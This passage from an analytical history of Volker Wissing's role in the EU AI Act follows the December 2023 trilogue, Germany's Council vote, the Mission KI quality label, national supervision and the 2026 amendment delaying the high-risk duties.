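| Threshold for systemic risk | None | 10^25 computing operations in training; other criteria possible, such as user numbers |
| Codes | The main instrument | A way to meet the legal duties until standards replace them |
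| Oversight | A body that could write guidelines and check cards | An AI Office in the Commission |
| Sanctions | None at first | Fines, under the law as adopted, from August 2026 |
| Research and development | Not mentioned | Outside the law |

The threshold is ten to the power of 25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model. Brantner told the committee her ministry had heard that two American models, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, were above it. Parsa Marvi of the SPD doubted that computing power was the right measure, since the trend was towards smaller models. Brantner replied that the criteria could change with the technology.

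Brandl thought most of the joint paper had not made it into the result. Brantner disagreed and said the paper had made "a very noticeable difference" compared with the starting positions of Parliament and the Council. Hacker judged that the three countries' opposition had very probably failed.

The codes of practice, the later role for standards and the limited burden on models without systemic risk support Brantner. So does the change in the upper tier, where Spain's text of 28 November no longer included the database entry and audits from its 5 November draft among the duties for models. But her starting point makes the paper look more influential than it was. Parliament had given up uniform rules in October, before the three governments wrote the paper, and the Commission softened the tiers only a day after they circulated it. The resistance since 10 November probably had more effect than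 the paper itself.

Hacker's view is better supported on the central questions. The three governments had opposed tiers and binding norms for models, and the agreement contained both. The threshold for the upper tier also moved against them, from 10^26 operations in Spain's text of 28 November to 10^25, so the tier could include more models. The delay before fines could begin resembles the observation period they had proposed only slightly, if at all.

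The outcome was a defeat by Wissing's standard, because the law would now regulate the technology as well as its applications. Bernhard Rohleder of Bitkom (2023) complained on 9 December that the compromise went too far on generative AI and intervened deeply in the technology.

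## The committee hearing, the final vote and national implementation, from December 2023

On 13 December 2023, five days after the trilogue agreement, the Bundestag's Digital Committee heard from the two ministries in charge of the AI Act and then from Wissing, who had come to report on his own ministry's plans. He arrived at 16:15 and the meeting had to end by 17:00, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 54. Sitzung* (2023). The committee dropped its second round of questions for lack of time, and much of the first round concerned broadband and mobile networks. Johannes Schätzl of the SPD mentioned a visit that spring, but only to compare figures on 5G coverage.

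### Wissing before the Digital Committee

Wissing called AI the great "game changer". According to the Bundestag record, he said a European solution was right but that he did not want Europe to become the most strictly regulated market. He promised to follow the AI Act constructively but "not uncritically".

Wissing would not say whether the trilogue result was good. He told the FDP member Maximilian Funke-Kaiser that the written text was not yet available and that the details mattered. He added that if he speculated, people would quickly accuse him of wanting to reject the compromise. He repeated his test from November in a slightly softer form, saying that the law should "if possible" regulate the application and not the technology.

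Wissing's warning that rules for the technology would soon be outdated is plausible, especially for a fixed technical threshold, although the negotiators had allowed for changes to the criteria. His fear that the rules would drive developers away is less convincing. The AI Act applies to companies that sell in the EU wherever they are based, so a developer that moves to California must still comply unless it gives up its European customers. A start-up might, however, choose to launch elsewhere first.

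Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU said he agreed with the position Wissing had taken in the press but did not have the impression that it had entered the negotiations. He said that the digital ministry had played no role in the committee's discussion of the AI Act and that the witnesses from the other two ministries had not mentioned Wissing's position. He blamed the division of digital policy among several ministries.

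Brandl was wrong about the witnesses, since earlier in the same meeting Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry had credited Wissing with formulating the government's general direction. Brandl's main complaint was stronger, because the trilogue result contained binding rules for models, which Wissing had argued against.

Wissing called the AI Act a "particularly unsuitable" example, pointing to his work in the G7 and the Telecommunications Council. He said the ministries always found common positions very quickly, while negotiations were still under way, so there was no friction or delay. Within seven weeks, a dispute within the government over the final vote had contradicted this.

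### Mission KI and its quality label

Funke-Kaiser asked what companies needed besides legal certainty. He cited an estimate that German economic output would grow by 330 billion euros if half of all companies used AI. Wissing replied that the figure could also be read as a warning that companies that did not use AI might fall behind. He was particularly worried that small and medium-sized firms would recognise AI's importance too late.

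His answer was "Mission KI" (Mission AI), a national programme that his ministry had designed. It had three parts:

- linking data spaces across different sectors of the economy;
- a funding scheme for AI innovations;
- test standards for a voluntary quality label for AI applications.

Wissing also wanted the state to build its own expertise in assessing AI. In December 2023 the ministry was still setting up a programme for this, with centres planned in Berlin and in Kaiserslautern, where the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence is based. The Kaiserslautern centre opened in July 2024, according to the FDP's *Deutschland zum KI-Land machen* (2024). The centres were meant to let companies test practical applications and to help them with legal questions.

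The label was consistent with what Wissing had been saying since January 2023, when he reportedly favoured transparency and certification over strict rules. It would be voluntary and would apply to applications rather than models. A firm selling a customer-service chatbot, which is subject to few requirements under the AI Act, could use the label to show customers that its product had been tested.

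A voluntary label cannot replace the compulsory assessment for high-risk systems. A provider that expects to fail the test will not apply for the label, and customers learn nothing from a missing label unless most good products carry one. The label could therefore supplement the AI Act, mainly for products with few legal duties, but was not an alternative to the Act.

### How Germany came to approve the law

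The member states' ambassadors were due to vote on the agreed text on 2 February 2024 in Coreper, the committee that prepares the Council's decisions. Germany's vote was very important. The Council adopts such laws by qualified majority, and four or more states with over 35 percent of the EU's population can block them. IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act* named France, Austria, Germany and Italy as the states with reservations. Together they had nearly half the EU's population, but without Germany the other three had only about 30 percent and would have needed more allies to block the law.

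In mid-January several states complained of "inconsistencies" that could cause legal uncertainty. Mangin reported in *Artificial intelligence* that France and Germany also wanted to revisit the rules on general-purpose AI because they feared for their own AI companies. Belgium, which now held the Council presidency, presented the final text later that month. Some states, led by France, were still trying to change parts of it in the last week of January, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions*.

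The German government had no agreed position. On 29 January, four days before the vote, Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024) reported that the Chancellery had intervened. The SPD and the Greens supported the compromise, while the FDP, and especially Wissing's ministry, resisted it.

Part of the industry that Wissing wanted to protect did not share his willingness to risk the law's failure. In a statement of 26 January, the German AI Association, KI Bundesverband (2024), expressed surprise at the dispute over Germany's approval. It criticised parts of the law, particularly the definition of AI, but asked whether failure might do more damage. It warned that the European elections and the formation of a new Commission could delay a new attempt and leave ordinary companies unsure for months about introducing AI products.

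Wissing gave way on 30 January. Ersen, Rinke and Chambers (2024) reported in *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act* that he said the wrangling had ended "with an acceptable compromise". Four sources had already told them that the FDP had dropped its objections. Table.Media reported that the economics and justice ministries had announced Germany would vote yes. Euractiv wrote that Wissing had become isolated from the coalition partners and had to drop his reservations.

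It is unclear what Wissing got in return. He claimed improvements that would spare small and medium-sized businesses disproportionate requirements, but Ersen and colleagues noted that he gave no details. A source told Brussels reporters that there had been few last-minute changes to the text, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. France, by contrast, could point to regular updates of the threshold for systemic risk and a mention of business secrecy in a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles).

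The coalition's compromise probably consisted mostly of a promise about implementation. In his statement, Wissing said Germany would use "the maximum scope to avoid double regulation", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024). Double regulation occurs, for example, when the maker of a medical device containing AI has to meet overlapping requirements from two EU laws. Three days later, Habeck also promised lean structures and as little red tape as possible. These promises had some value for companies, but they did not change the rules for models.

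The ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February. BMWK (2024), the economics ministry, quoted Habeck and Justice Minister Marco Buschmann in its announcement, but not Wissing. Buschmann, who belonged to the same party as Wissing, called it "a good day for innovation". The ministry listed these German successes, among others:

- Europe will have no AI-driven social scoring, and no emotion recognition in the workplace.
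- Remote biometric identification faces strict limits.
- Companies can test innovations in "regulatory sandboxes", which Germany had proposed.
- The duties for general-purpose models are limited and as simple as possible, partly because of German pressure.

The government got less on biometrics than it originally wanted. The coalition agreement had called for European law to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces, but the AI Act only restricts it. The claim about models is fair but incomplete, since Germany had asked in November for no binding rules on them at all.

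The European Parliament adopted the law in March 2024, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May.

### Sovereignty, simplicity and "digital only"

Once the law was settled, Wissing spoke more about Germany's place in the AI race. In April 2024, shortly before he travelled to China with Scholz, he told the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that Germany was, next to the United States, "the leading AI nation worldwide", followed by Japan and China. The FDP's *Eine Frage der Souveränität* (2024) quotes him as saying that Germany had the second-most AI patent applications in the world. He also pointed to Aleph Alpha and more than 500 AI start-ups.

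The party's page linked the patent claim to a press release of 18 March from the German Patent and Trade Mark Office. National patent offices mainly count applications for protection in their own country, where domestic companies naturally do well, so their figures cannot establish a world ranking. China is far ahead of every other country in worldwide counts. Patents are also a poor guide to who builds large models. American companies dominated that field, according to Brandl's figures from the previous November.

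Wissing's conclusion, which did not depend on the ranking, was that AI could come only from partners who share Germany's values, such as the members of the G7 or the OECD. He said that regulation based on values was particularly important for Europe. He added that Europe must not become dependent on California either, which he called "a question of sovereignty". In 2023 he had used the same fear of dependence mainly to argue against bans and excessive rules, but now he presented regulation as part of what made European AI distinctive.

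On 27 May, six days after the Council's final vote, he and the digital ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania published a paper called *Make it simple*. They addressed it to the European Commission that would take office after the June elections. According to the FDP's *Weniger Bürokratie, bessere Verfügbarkeit von Daten* (2024), Wissing said that the EU had passed a considerable number of digital laws and should now pause and implement them. The four ministers wanted:

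- an "SME test" for every new EU law, to weigh its costs and benefits for small and medium-sized firms;
- sandboxes in which companies and public bodies can try out digital tools without having to meet every rule at once;
- more support for computing centres that can train large language models, with better access for start-ups;
- a data economy worth ten percent of the EU's economic output by 2030.

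The SME test would have applied to future laws, so it came too late for the AI Act. The request for computing centres is slightly inconsistent with Wissing's call in the same context for less state intervention. But it addresses a problem that lighter regulation cannot solve, because a European start-up cannot train a large model without access to computing power.

After the AI Act came into force in August 2024, Wissing told the German Press Agency in an interview that he would have liked a more innovation-friendly law, "but in the end, a compromise is better than no regulation at all." According to an AfD member, he had considered the Act's possible failure less serious than getting it wrong in December 2023. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been defending a law that his own government had voted for.

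Wissing's remaining worry was legal uncertainty. He said that start-ups wanted to develop technology rather than employ lawyers, and that AI developers would avoid Europe if they could never tell whether they were complying with the law.

In October he and Habeck invited more than 1,500 people to the government's digital summit in Frankfurt. The FDP reported that Wissing promised a "business-friendly implementation" of the AI Act there and said the aim was to make Germany the leading AI country in Europe. The slogan that drew attention, "digital only", was about public services. According to heise online's *Digital summit* (2024), he wanted the state to stop paying for both paper and digital versions of the same service, partly because digital services generate data.

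### Lean supervision and the missing law

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. National parliaments cannot relax the duties it places on companies, but they still have to decide which authorities enforce it, how those authorities work and how they impose fines. The Bundestag's Digital Committee held a public hearing on these decisions, titled "Nationale Spielräume" (national leeway), on 15 May 2024 (*Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung*, 2024).

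Wissing wanted supervision to be "lean and user-oriented". He told the German Press Agency that Germany would strengthen existing supervisory and market-surveillance bodies, which companies already knew, rather than create a new one. A manufacturer of machines with built-in AI could then deal with the authority that already checks its machines. But many authorities would need AI expertise, and they might interpret the same rule differently. Wissing had already complained about such differences among the data protection authorities of the German states. To address this problem, later German drafts of the implementing law gave the central role to the Federal Network Agency, the existing regulator of telecommunications and energy networks.

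Lean supervision in Germany could not loosen the rules on general-purpose models, the part of the law Wissing had opposed most, because the Commission's AI Office oversees those models. Germany's choices mainly affected companies that develop or use AI systems for particular purposes.

In a state government press release, Bavaria's digital minister, Fabian Mehring, complained that it was "completely unclear" which national authority would enforce the rules and where its experts would come from. He also accused the federal government of failing to take an active part in the European debate in time.

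Member states had until August 2025 to name their authorities. The coalition's collapse in November 2024 left a minority government. A week later, Bitkom (2024) counted 334 digital projects from the coalition agreement and the Digitalstrategie, of which the government had completed 32 percent and not begun 10.5 percent. Bitkom urged the government to finish as many as possible before the election in February.

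Wissing shared formal responsibility for the AI Act once he became justice minister in November 2024, but he had little time to use it. The implementing law had not passed when he left office in May 2025, three months before the deadline. His government therefore left developers unsure which authority would supervise them, although he had warned that they would avoid places where the rules were uncertain.

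### After Wissing

The Bundestag passed the implementing law in June 2026, ten months after the deadline. Negotiators for the Council and Parliament had already reached a provisional deal on 7 May to weaken the EU's AI Act, Reuters reported. The amendment came into force in July. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) also addresses "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm.

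The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not the Commission's powers over model developers:

| Rules | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans, such as the one on social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce the duties for models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
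| High-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The delay partly supports Wissing. He had said that companies needed simple rules they could put into practice, and the technical standards meant to explain the high-risk duties were not ready in time. But the duties the EU postponed apply to applications, which he had preferred to regulate, while the rules for models, which he had expected to fit badly, took effect on schedule. This suggests that regulating applications was harder in practice than his slogan implied. The timing does not prove that the model rules work well, since the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2026.

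His warning that developers would leave is harder to assess. A company may move for money, staff or computing power, and the high-risk rules that would burden many smaller firms do not yet apply.

Wissing had accepted the AI Act and looked for relief in its implementation. Karsten Wildberger, a former retail executive who succeeded him as digital minister, at first went further and tried to change the law itself. In 2025 his ministry asked for a one-year delay and major relaxations of the act, according to MLex's *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act*. The ministry wanted to lighten the duties of small and medium-sized firms and abolish the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which public bodies and some companies examine how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they use it.

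In September 2026, Wildberger urged international oversight of AI. Wissing had also favoured a global approach, but the G7 code he promoted gave nobody the power to inspect developers.
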